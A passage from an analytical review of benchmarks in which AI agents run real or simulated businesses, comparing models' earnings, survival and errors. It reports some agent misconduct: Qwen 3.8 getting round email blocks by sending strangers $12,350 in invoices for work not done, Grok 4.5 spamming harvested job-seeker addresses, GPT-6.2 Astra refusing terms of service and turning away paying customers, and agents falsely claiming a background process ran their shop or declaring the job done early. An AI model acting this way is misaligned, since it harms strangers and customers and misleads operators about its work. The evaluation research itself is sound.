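| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| Kimi K3 | below the top ten | about $3,200 | |
| **September** | | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

Every model with both single-player and Arena scores earned less in the Arena, where it had competitors, but earnings fell much more for some models than for others. Opus 5 ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol in single-player runs but below it in the Arena. The order of Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 also reversed. Andon Labs says the September games match the single-player results, which is true of GPT-6 Sol's clear lead but not of the order of the models behind it.

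Neither swap is surprising. Opus 5's single-player lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was $1,562, which chance could easily produce in so few runs, and Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 finished only $164 apart in the Arena. The April result is harder to attribute to chance. Opus 4.7 lost despite a single-player lead of $3,413 over GPT-5.5, about 1.9 times the standard error of the gap (if the leaderboard's ± figures are standard errors).

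Across the rounds from April to September, the single-player order of ten pairs of rivals is known or can be inferred from September's top ten. Seven pairs kept that order in the Arena. A model with a large single-player lead therefore usually beats its rival in the Arena too, but a lead of $1,500 is a poor predictor of who would win a direct contest. The ten pairs are weaker evidence than ten separate contests would be because they overlap, with GPT-5.5 alone appearing in three of them.

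Four games are also a very small sample. GPT-6 Sol won three in September, but if the three models were equally good, there would still be a one in three chance that one of them would win at least three games. GPT-6 Sol was already the favourite because of its single-player scores, and the chance of that particular model winning at least three would be one in nine.

Balances from different rounds aren't comparable because the competitors change. Grok 4.7 came last in September with more money than GPT-5.6 Sol had when it won in July. Grok may be the better trader, or it may have had an easier year because no competitor was making and breaking price agreements. Andon Labs could tell these explanations apart by entering the same unchanged model in every round.

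### Fifteen real businesses

Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench) differs much more from the original simulation. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each had to think up five businesses and run them with $1,000 apiece. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to start sub-agents. The agents had to work without human help. They couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, and had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. They also had to sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

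All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the sales and the loss for each one, and Faisal gives the revenue. Each model's revenue plus its losses roughly equals what it spent.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Spending | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
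| Smallest loss | $18 | $95 | $130 |
| Largest loss | $254 | $503 | $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it lost the least money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. Most of its revenue came from two businesses, which prepared energy-code reports for builders and printed same-day funeral programmes. The funeral business had the most revenue of the 15 businesses, $338 from two sales, but also the largest loss. It must have spent about $840 to get those two orders.

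All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, so its 11 sales came from about 650 clicks. Businesses run by people typically manage about 4%. At that rate and the same average price, Fable 5.2's clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly as much as it spent. That supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business, although more orders would have cost more to fulfil.

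The losses exclude the cost of running the models, which can be far more than the businesses spend. In a similar trial by Bottleneck Labs, the agents used about $2,800 of model time and spent $360 on their businesses.

### Why doing nothing would have won

A business that never spent a dollar would have finished ahead of all 15. GPT-6.2 Astra came closest to spending nothing, with an average of $65 per business spent on advertising and little on anything else. Andon Labs says the model calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs added that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

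Caution also kept Astra from doing business. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. It read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

A short trial favours this behaviour because a new business pays its costs first and earns the money back later. Suppose a business spends $300 in its first three days and then makes $20 a day. It is $300 down when a 77-hour trial ends and ranks far below a business that did nothing. It breaks even on day 18 and is $840 ahead by day 60.

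The same would happen in Vending-Bench 2 if Andon Labs ended the run after 77 simulated hours. An idle agent would have paid about $6 in fees, while a good one would have paid for its first stock and might still be waiting for delivery. Over the full year, the idle agent goes bankrupt and the good one makes thousands of dollars.

The MMM-Bench trial lasted 77 hours, which is too short to distinguish a business with high starting costs from one that will never make a profit. Fable 5.2 spent about $2.45 for every dollar it took in. At that rate, a longer trial would have increased its losses, but with more time the model might have learned which advertisements worked and stopped paying for the others.

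The ranking is also uncertain, because each average comes from only five businesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is $113 per business, about 1.3 times its standard error. One business, the funeral printer, accounts for half of Fable 5.2's total loss. The only statistically clear lead is Astra's over Gemini 4 Neon. All the businesses ran in the same few days before Christmas, when demand is unusual.

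MMM-Bench can't show whether models' ranking in single-player simulation holds with real customers, because only one of its three models, Fable 5.2, has a reported Vending-Bench 2 score. Related models from OpenAI and Google lead the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, well ahead of Fable 5.2. But in MMM-Bench the OpenAI model had the smallest loss and the Google model the largest, so neither result could be predicted simply from the related model's simulated score.

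Fable 5.2 bought cautiously in the simulation, as 新智元 reported, but with real money it spent more than either rival. It may have spent more because it believed its customers were real, or because advertising a website requires different decisions from stocking a machine.

### Sleeping agents and unordered invoices

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial with far looser rules. Seven models each received $300, an unrestricted computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself.

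Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. A 72-hour trial therefore doesn't show that an agent can do 72 hours of work.

The agents that stayed busy caused more trouble. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from a public forum and repeatedly sent them advertisements for a CV-rewriting service. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's software for a fee. When its email providers blocked it for sending too much email, it switched to sending invoices, because the payment company would email those itself. It sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work it hadn't done.

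When complaints arrived, Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and voided every invoice. The largest was for $599, nearly twice Qwen's $300 budget. If one stranger had paid it, Qwen would have been the only one of the seven to make a profit, not counting the cost of running the model.

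## Simulated supermarkets and vending networks: RetailBench and AutoVend

A single vending machine holds so few products that an agent can review them all every day. Two simulations from 2026 are much larger. In RetailBench, an agent runs a supermarket with up to 96 products, and in AutoVend, it runs 20 vending machines and chooses from a catalogue of 1,372 products. Both also include a rule-based baseline, a fixed inventory-control program that manages the same business without a language model. Comparing an agent's results with the baseline's helps show whether the agent manages the business well or only keeps it open.

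### A supermarket with rent to pay

Linghua Zhang and three colleagues published *RetailBench* in March 2026. It simulates a supermarket that opens in September 1991, using sales records from Dominick's, an American grocery chain. The agent sets prices and orders stock. Each product has five suppliers, which differ in price, quality and delivery time. Cheap suppliers tend to sell poor goods, which lead to returns and to bad reviews that reduce later sales.

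Orders take up to seven days to arrive, and the agent can't know the exact day. Stock loses value evenly over its shelf life, so an item that cost $3 and keeps for 30 days is valued at $2 after ten days. The simulation removes items once they expire. Deliveries that don't fit in the store wait in a queue until there is space. The store pays a fixed rent every day, so an agent that spends too much on stock may run out of money for rent before the goods sell.

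The researchers set three levels of difficulty:

| | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 25 | 96 | 96 |
| Starting cash | $10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Daily rent | $250 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| News items per day | none | none | 20, mostly irrelevant |

Seven models were tested at every level, usually with three runs each. The next table gives each model's average days in business and average daily income.

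| | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58 days, $183 | 55 days, $255 | 57 days, $176 |
| Gemini-3 Fast | 51 days, $295 | 43 days, $449 | 35 days, $651 |
| GLM-4.6 | 52 days, $125 | 54 days, $132 | 53 days, $203 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 62 days, $337 | 51 days, $398 | 34 days, $365 |
| Kimi-K2 Thinking | 54 days, $169 | 37 days, $356 | 44 days, $313 |
| OpenAI-5.1 Mini | 52 days, $122 | 56 days, $224 | 55 days, $335 |
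| Qwen-235B | 38 days, $237 | 29 days, $179 | 40 days, $268 |
| Average | 52 days, $203 | 46 days, $282 | 45 days, $311 |
| Rule-based baseline | 180 days, $729 | 180 days, $2,809 | 180 days, $2,749 |

None of the models reached day 180. The longest run, by Grok-4.1 Fast at the Easy level, ended after 88 days.

The starting cash covers 40 days of rent at the Easy level and 50 days at Middle and Hard. If the store closes once it can't pay, an agent that never ordered anything would last about that long. On average, the models lasted 12 days longer than this at Easy but about four days less at Middle and Hard, where most of them would have stayed open about as long or longer by doing nothing.

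Models that earned more did not survive longer. At the Hard level, Gemini-3 Fast had the highest income and nearly the shortest survival, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest income and survived longest. The rank correlation between survival and income, calculated from the published averages, is 0.14 at Easy, −0.18 at Middle and −0.71 at Hard. With seven models and so few runs, even −0.71 could be due to chance, but there is a plausible mechanism for a negative correlation.

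If income means sales revenue, Gemini-3 Fast took in about $23,000 over 35 days at the Hard level and paid about $35,000 in rent. To use up its starting $50,000 as well, it must have spent about $38,000 on stock. The same calculation gives only about $3,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2. An agent that buys too much goes bankrupt sooner than one that hardly trades, so surviving for a long time in RetailBench can be a sign of excessive caution.

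### More products, same attention

The Middle level has nearly four times as many products as Easy, and the baseline's income rose almost as much. The models' income rose by only 39%, while their rent quadrupled. Adding news at the Hard level made little further difference to the averages.

The models considered a smaller share of the store's products at the Hard level than at the Easy level. They considered between five and nine of 25 products a day at Easy, and between five and 13 of 96 at Hard. Gemini-3 Fast, which accepts the longest input of the seven models, considered the most products at every level.

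The models also relied on a narrow range of information. For the products in their daily plans, they looked up stock levels on 95% of days and sales on 85%, but return rates on only 42% and customer reviews on 13%. Reviews affect demand, and the models tended to sell more in runs where they consulted more reviews. Customers returned 11% of the models' goods at the Easy level and 18% at Hard, compared with less than 1% for the baseline.

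Some errors were much cruder. *RetailBench* lists more than 300 implausible orders and price changes across all runs. Kimi-K2 Thinking once ordered 18,000 cans of one soup, enough to fill 45% of the store, and also changed a price from $0.25 to $999. In other runs, daily plans included products that don't exist. One model needed a date for a search and assumed it was January 2023, although it could have looked up the date in the simulation.

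### Different agent designs

The researchers also tried several harnesses at the Easy level. In their own design, called Evolving Strategy & Execution, the agent starts each day by studying the data and writing a strategy, and can't order anything yet. It then places orders and changes prices but can't rewrite the strategy. In two reflection designs, the agent writes a critique of its own work after each day or each step. A fourth design, Plan-and-Act, separates planning from execution. Three models have results for all four:

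| Average days in business | GLM-4.6 | Kimi-K2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving Strategy & Execution | 52 | 54 | 81 |
| Reflection after each day | 55 | 58 | 64 |
| Reflection after each step | 52 | 52 | 56 |
| Plan-and-Act | 48 | 49 | 64 |

GPT-5.2 lasted longest with every harness, which suggests that the choice of model mattered at least as much as the harness. Its average and best results are identical with each harness, so each figure probably comes from a single run. The researchers' own harness had the best average across the eight models tested, but three of the eight lasted longer with daily reflection.

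Models have since improved on these results. The revised *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that a few of the seven models then tested lasted all 180 days. Even the best of these runs ended far behind the baseline in sales and net worth.

The gap to that baseline is hard to interpret because the program uses information about the simulation that the agents can't see. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) points out that a comparison like this mixes two kinds of failure. An agent may not know something important, or it may know it and not act on it.

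### Twenty machines and one warehouse

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 40,000 CNY (Chinese yuan) to run 20 vending machines in Shanghai for 180 simulated days. Each machine holds up to 200 items and starts empty. Customers want different things at different locations, which include factories, university buildings, apartment blocks, hotels and offices. The baseline uses only information that the agents can also get.

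To sell goods, the agent first orders them to a shared warehouse, where they arrive about three days later. It then sends staff, who work only on working days, to put them in a machine. This costs 35 CNY per machine per day, however much the staff do there. Goods expire after 30 or 90 days, and the agent pays a fine of 1,000 CNY for each expired item a customer buys. It also pays 80 CNY a day for the machines and 0.03 CNY a day for each item in the warehouse.

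The score is net assets, meaning cash plus unexpired stock valued at cost. Cash can fall below zero without ending the run, so no agent can go bankrupt. An agent that did nothing would finish with 25,600 CNY.

### How AutoVend sets demand

The simulation first calculates how attractive each product in a machine is to customers:

attraction = b × √f × min(1, q/5) × (p/p₀)^(−ε) × E

Here b is the product's basic appeal at that machine, f is the fraction of the machine that is full, and q is the number of units of the product on the shelf. The agent's price is p, the reference price is p₀, and ε is the price elasticity at that type of site. E adjusts for temperature, rain and holidays.

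If the agent charges 6 CNY for a drink with a reference price of 5 CNY at a site where ε is 3, the drink's attraction falls to 58% of its basic level. The simulation multiplies this by 0.71 if the machine is half full, and by a further 0.6 if only three bottles are left. With all three reductions, the drink has a quarter of the attraction it would have in a full machine at the reference price.

The simulation calculates the expected number of purchases for the day by adding up the attraction of everything in the machine and weighing the total against the option of buying nothing. It then adds random variation, which partly carries over to the following days. Each purchase goes to a product with a probability proportional to its attraction. A late restocking visit therefore reduces sales in two ways, because some products sell out and the emptier machine makes the rest less attractive. The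 agent sees only its sales, so it doesn't know how much demand it missed.

Shi and colleagues estimated basic appeal from six months of records covering 220,128 items sold by 99 real machines. To check the result, they re-estimated the model from the earlier records alone and simulated the following eight weeks for 67 machines, using the products those machines actually held.

The simulation reproduced total sales well, coming within 0.7% of real sales, but reproduced the sales of individual machines only approximately. For a single machine in a single week, the errors added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeats the machine's average over the previous four weeks. The simulation ranked products by sales within a machine roughly correctly, with a median rank correlation of 0.58.

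The check used reference prices and neutral weather, so it didn't test how customers react to prices, weather or holidays. The researchers chose the price sensitivities, profit margins, shelf lives and operating costs themselves. Results for well-stocked machines are also uncertain, because a typical real shelf had only about 6% of the attraction of the researchers' fully stocked reference shelf. An agent that fills its machines with popular products therefore goes far beyond what the records cover.

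### One model out of five beat the rules

AutoVend's baseline follows standard rules of inventory control. It estimates demand from the last 30 days and sets a target stock that balances lost sales against the cost of leftover goods. If a missed sale costs 2 CNY in profit and an unsold item costs 0.50 CNY, the baseline aims to stock enough to meet demand 80% of the time (2 / (2 + 0.5)). It restocks the machines weekly, chooses products by their past sales, and adjusts prices by trying changes and comparing profits.

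| | Net assets (CNY) | Coefficient of variation | Average shelf space in use | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 11.0% | 89% | 0.60% |
| Rule-based baseline | 210,970 | | 65% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 11.3% | 61% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 20.3% | 82% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 11.0% | 32% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 45.6% | 42% | 0.60% |

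All 15 runs by the five models ended above the starting 40,000 CNY, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs beat the baseline, a simple program operating the same machines. Kimi K3 more than doubled its money on average, yet its gain was only 30% of the baseline's.

Three runs per model are enough for the main result, since GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over the baseline is about five times the standard error of its mean. The order further down the ranking is less certain, because the gaps between GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3, are smaller than their standard errors. Every run also used the same frozen world and random seed, so it is unknown whether the ranking would hold with other sites, products or costs.

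When Shi and colleagues ran the baseline with three different seeds, its results varied by only 1.1%. Luck with customers therefore makes little difference in this simulation, and most of Kimi K3's 45.6% variation between runs must come from its own decisions. As in the first Vending-Bench, consistency did not indicate skill. Claude Sonnet 5.5's results varied as little as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but it ended with a third of GPT-6.1 Sol's net assets.

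Individual measures of efficiency can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, but it stocked so little that its machines were completely empty on about a quarter of machine-days. GPT-6.1 Sol earned the most despite setting by far the worst prices. Shi and colleagues estimate that better prices for the same goods would have earned it another 30 CNY per machine per day, or about 109,000 CNY over the run. That estimate depends on price sensitivities they assumed and did not test.

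DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned the most per dollar of model fees. Its fees were about $3 per run, judging by the published ratios, while GPT-6.1 Sol's were about $240. But GPT-6.1 Sol earned 175,000 CNY more, so someone with only one vending network would still do better with it.

### Why simple rules are hard to beat

Deb and Krishnan tested whether models do worse than simple rules because they misread the situation. Their agents order stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Each week the agents see only indirect signs of problems such as port congestion, failing suppliers and sudden changes in demand, and they have to write down what they think is happening before they order.

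The simplest baseline in this test ignores all those signs and orders up to a fixed target:

target = average weekly demand × L + z × σ × √L

L is the number of weeks the stock has to cover, σ is how much weekly demand varies, and z sets the safety margin. With average weekly demand of 20 units, L = 4, σ = 4 and z = 1.67, the target is about 93 units. If the importer has 60 units in stock or on the way, the order is 33 units.

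Deb and Krishnan also built a program that receives the same weekly information as the agents and calculates how likely each hidden problem is. Unlike the agents, it has the exact probabilities that govern the simulation. On a scale where the simple rule scores 0 and this program scores 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.23.

Each of the four models noticed between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problem began. The two that did worse than the simple rule noticed problems slightly faster than the others, but they had difficulty deciding what to do about them. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised a two-week canal closure, then paid for air freight, fixed its shipping rates for four weeks and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and it sold about 20 a week.

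Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another run. It identified the port congestion but counted 104 units in transit as available stock, including goods delayed by the congestion. It ordered nothing more, and its shelves were empty for four weeks. Each model played each of the 50 scenarios once, so these cases may not be typical, but the averages over all 50 are more reliable.

Language models can beat simple rules when demand changes in ways the rules don't allow for. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 1,320 single-product ordering problems, many with sudden shifts in demand or lost deliveries. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 on its own and a standard rule scored 0.445. The best result, 0.538, came from giving the model the rule's recommendation and letting it decide whether to follow it. The model was better than the rule at noticing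 changes but worse at calculating quantities.

How hard a baseline is to beat therefore depends on the people who write it. The AutoVend program uses established knowledge of how to run a warehouse, while the agents received no advice on strategy. The agents might have done better with the program's recommendations, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

### Mismanagement instead of breakdown

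Shi and colleagues looked through the AutoVend runs for errors and describe four cases:

- On day 170, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites. The simulation rejected all 49 of its instructions because the warehouse didn't have enough of the products it had chosen. The agent had checked only the total, which was 4,701 items.
- In another run, Kimi K3 ordered the same set of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, including some that hadn't sold at all in that time. It already had 2,158 units of one of them and bought 80 more.
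- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent staff to a campus machine on two days in a row. The machine had made 5.14 CNY between the visits, and the second visit cost 35 CNY and added four items.
- GLM-5.3-Flash tried to put four units of a product in each of four machines when only three were left in the warehouse. It corrected this at once, but gave the same four impossible instructions five days later.

In the first Vending-Bench, a single wrong belief about a delivery could end all trading, as in the run where the agent wrote to the FBI. The AutoVend agents made their mistakes while still running the business. Each of these mistakes cost little, and the last one was easy to put right. They become expensive through repetition. Visiting all 20 machines once a week for 180 days costs about 18,000 CNY, while visiting them on each of some 120 working days costs 84,000 CNY. The difference of 66,000 CNY is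 nearly as large as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's shortfall against the baseline. (The four cases don't show how often such errors happened, so this is only an illustration of scale.)

GLM-5.3-Flash's repeated instructions come closest to the loss of coherence that long simulations are meant to detect. AutoVend gives agents a permanent notebook of 6,000 characters, more than enough to record a shortage of one product. The agent handled the error well each time but didn't apply the lesson later.

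Shi and colleagues also found that net assets grew more slowly in days 136–165 than in days 16–45 in 13 of the 15 runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made more gross profit in the later period, but higher warehouse and visiting costs offset most of the increase.

This comparison can't show that the agents got worse. The simulated year begins on 1 January 2025, so the early period falls in winter and includes the Lunar New Year, while the later one runs from mid-May to mid-June. The agents also had different stock by then and may already have made the easiest improvements. Still, the slowdown is evidence against the idea that agents steadily turn experience into higher profits.

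Whether a mismanaged business fails depends partly on how much rent the benchmark's designers charge. One day's rent is 2% of the starting cash in RetailBench's Middle level, compared with 0.2% for AutoVend's daily fee. At 2%, the AutoVend agents would have paid 800 CNY a day instead of 80, or 129,600 CNY more over the run. With the same decisions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3 would on average have finished in debt, while GPT-6.1 Sol would still have had about 180,000 CNY.

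## Simulated online shops and start-ups

An agent that runs an online shop can go bankrupt while selling at a profit. Online marketplaces usually hold the seller's money for days after a sale, but the seller has to pay for stock and fees straight away. With a vending machine, the cash from a sale is available as soon as someone collects the coins.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a small shop that buys an item from its supplier only after a customer has ordered it. (The first author, Qiming Shi, also led the AutoVend study.) *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents run up to four shops that share one warehouse. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) has agents sell to business customers in several countries. All three simulations come from teams at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, and use its data. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi,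 Vedere and Wang, 2026) uses a clothing shop that runs on real shop software. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) replaces the shop with a start-up that earns money by completing contracts.

| | Simulated period | Starting money | Models | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MerchantBench | 365 days | 3,000 CNY | 8 | 3 in each of two harnesses |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | 100,000 CNY | 18 | 5 |
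| Business Arena | 30 days that stand for a year | $80,000 | 15 | 10 |
| StoreBench | 11 tasks of 30–45 days, one of 365 | an established shop | 7 | 99 short, 9 full-year |
| YC-Bench | one year | $200,000 | 12 | 3 |

The shop agents choose products and suppliers, set prices, and handle orders and refunds. The start-up's agent chooses contracts and assigns eight employees to them.

### Bankrupt with money on the way

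In E-Commerce Bench, the agent pays a supplier in full as soon as they agree on a price. When a customer buys something, the agent ships it, and the marketplace holds the payment in escrow for nine days. The money then moves to the agent's marketplace wallet, and the agent has to withdraw it to a bank account before spending it. In one example, an order of 40 accessories cost 2,447 CNY and brought in its first cash on day 16.

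A run ends in bankruptcy if the bank balance is below zero on ten mornings in a row. This happened in ten of the 90 runs. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt twice, both times on day 17, before any of its sales revenue had left escrow.

Fan and colleagues trace the bankruptcies to stock that agents bought and couldn't sell. One Qwen3.5-Plus run filled four shops in January, never sold enough to recover its money, and went bankrupt in May. Some agents also left the bank balance negative when they could easily have covered the shortfall from the wallet. Across all runs, this was the case on 66 of the 177 mornings when the balance was negative.

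MerchantBench gives the agent much less starting money, 2,000 CNY in cash and a 1,000 CNY deposit that covers unpaid fines. The agent holds no stock, so it pays for each order immediately and receives the customer's payment some time after delivery. If an item costs 50 CNY and the payment takes 14 days (a made-up figure), the agent can finance 40 orders at once, or fewer than three a day. A very popular product therefore helps little until the shop has built up more cash.

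### Eighteen results for a year of trading

The score in E-Commerce Bench is the total money a model has in its bank account, wallet and escrow at the end of the year. The last column of this table shows how much of each model's spending on stock went to fraudulent suppliers, who make up 152 of the 576 suppliers in the simulation.

| | Mean final assets (CNY) | Coefficient of variation | Bankrupt runs | Spent on fraud |
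|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431,000 | 0.22 | 0 | 18.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805,000 | 0.23 | 0 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 702,000 | 0.98 | 2 | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498,000 | 0.46 | 0 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416,000 | 0.27 | 0 | 6.1% |
| GLM 5.2 (high effort) | 301,000 | 0.41 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 265,000 | 0.42 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259,000 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258,000 | 1.03 | 2 | 15.0% |
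| GLM 5.1 | 226,000 | 0.85 | 0 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 190,000 | 0.42 | 0 | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 190,000 | 0.53 | 0 | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 165,000 | 0.81 | 0 | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 130,000 | 1.00 | 2 | 12.6% |
| GLM 5.2 (max effort) | 115,000 | 0.62 | 0 | 19.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70,000 | 0.20 | 0 | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47,000 | 0.60 | 0 | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1,100 | – | 4 | 20.1% |

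GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 is nearly four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 is only a third of its standard error.

The spread between runs comes almost entirely from the models' own decisions. A fixed formula sets demand and a program decides which prices suppliers accept, so an agent that repeated the same actions would end with the same money. Two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt. If those two ended with almost nothing, the other three averaged about 1.17 million CNY, more than any other model except GPT-5.6 Sol.

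GLM 5.2 earned much less at maximum reasoning effort than at high effort, a gap of about 2.9 times its standard error. Andon Labs saw the same pattern with Claude Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench 2, so more reasoning doesn't reliably increase earnings.

Four shops bring in less than four times the sales of one. Each shop costs 500 CNY to open and 60 to 130 CNY a day to run. The formula also limits how much customers buy in each product category and each shop. On one Saturday with a promotion, demand for an accessory would have been 128 units without these limits, but the shop sold nine. The limits tighten as the agent adds similar products, because those products take sales from each other.

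Buying from fraudulent suppliers did little to lower a model's rank. GPT-5.6 Sol sent them 18.5% of its money and still came first, while Claude Opus 4.7 avoided them almost entirely and came eighth. Many of the frauds cause only partial losses. For example, a supplier may deliver 60 to 70% of an order or charge more than an honest competitor.

Few models learned to bargain better over the year. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat orders from honest suppliers and compared each price with the lowest one the agent had already obtained for that item. An agent that pays 100, 110 and then 120 CNY overpays by 10 and then by 20, while one that pays the same prices in reverse never overpays. The researchers then shuffled each agent's prices to see how much it would overpay if their order were random. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than their shuffled prices. (Alibaba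 also makes the Qwen models, so an independent repeat would be useful.)

The business results also only partly support the idea that agents' performance collapses late in a long run. Growth slowed after the first three months and didn't recover, but there was no general collapse at the end of the year.

### Permits and advertising

Business Arena includes several jobs that running a vending machine doesn't. The agent can advertise, borrow money and sell unpaid invoices at a discount. Import tariffs change during the run, and many products need a permit before the agent can sell them in a given country. Permits take time to arrive, so the agent has to apply in advance.

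| | Mean final net worth | Coefficient of variation | Runs that kept the $80,000 | Mean fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | 0.35 | 9 of 10 | $2,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | 0.28 | 10 | under $100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | 0.21 | 10 | $0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $125,952 | 0.22 | 10 | $100 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | 0.16 | 10 | $0 |
| Kimi K3 | $112,278 | 0.38 | 8 | $1,800 |
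| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | 0.39 | 4 | $6,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $93,066 | 0.34 | 6 | $6,200 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,423 | 0.57 | 3 | $5,800 |
| GLM 5.2 | $55,742 | 0.55 | 1 | $18,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $52,533 | 0.52 | 1 | $22,400 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $47,956 | 0.65 | 0 | $25,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | $43,064 | 0.82 | 1 | $23,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | 1.13 | 1 | $39,600 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | 1.34 | 0 | $51,800 |

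About half of the 150 runs lost money. An agent that did nothing would have paid $200 a day in overheads and finished with about $74,000, and six of the 15 models averaged less than that.

Fines explain most of those six models' losses. The fine is at least $500 for the first sale without a permit and at least $1,000 for the second, rising to at least $2,500 for the fifth and every later one. Ten such sales cost at least $20,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost about $39,200 on average and paid slightly more than that in fines, so the rest of its business roughly broke even. For the other five, fines were 62% to 87% of the average loss. These agents might have looked like average traders if they had checked the rules before selling, though the permits would also have cost money.

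Advertising is harder to judge. Pan and colleagues compared fixed strategies that spent on it in different ways. Small trial campaigns added $21.45 of net worth per dollar spent, and unrestricted spending added $4.94. But the unrestricted strategy spent almost six times as much, so it probably added more net worth in total. Three of the models, including Kimi K2.6, lost money on their advertising.

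With ten runs per model, Business Arena also gives a good estimate of how many runs a ranking needs. Pan and colleagues calculate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. For one run it is 0.626, and for an average of k runs it is

k × 0.626 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.626)

This gives 0.83 for three runs, 0.89 for five and 0.94 for ten. If the spread is similar in MerchantBench and YC-Bench, their three runs would be enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models with neighbouring scores. Even with ten runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is smaller than its standard error. All the runs used the same simulated market, so the ranking might differ in another one.

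### Shops left unattended

In MerchantBench, the agent can act twice a day, and some agents gradually stopped using these opportunities. Shi and colleagues compared activity during each participant's least active 30-day period. The three humans acted at every opportunity. GPT-5.6 Sol acted at 99% of opportunities in the simpler of the two harnesses, while Kimi K2.6 acted at 11%.

Inactivity sometimes followed from a wrong belief about the business:

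- On day 104, Kimi K2.6 decided in one run that its shop couldn't recover, although it could still have acted. It did nothing at 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities.
- Claude Opus 4.8 came to believe that removing weak products would send their customers to the others. Its range shrank from 47 products to three, even though each product's demand was independent.
- Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285, and stopped replacing products. It noticed the mistake only when the simulation continued past that day.

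In four of its nine runs of StoreBench's full-year task, Gemini 3.8 Flash falsely claimed that a background process was running the shop and waited for it. Those runs scored about 0.1, the same as a program that goes through every day without acting, while the model's other five runs averaged 0.80. In one of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol declared the job complete on day 185 of 365 and stopped.

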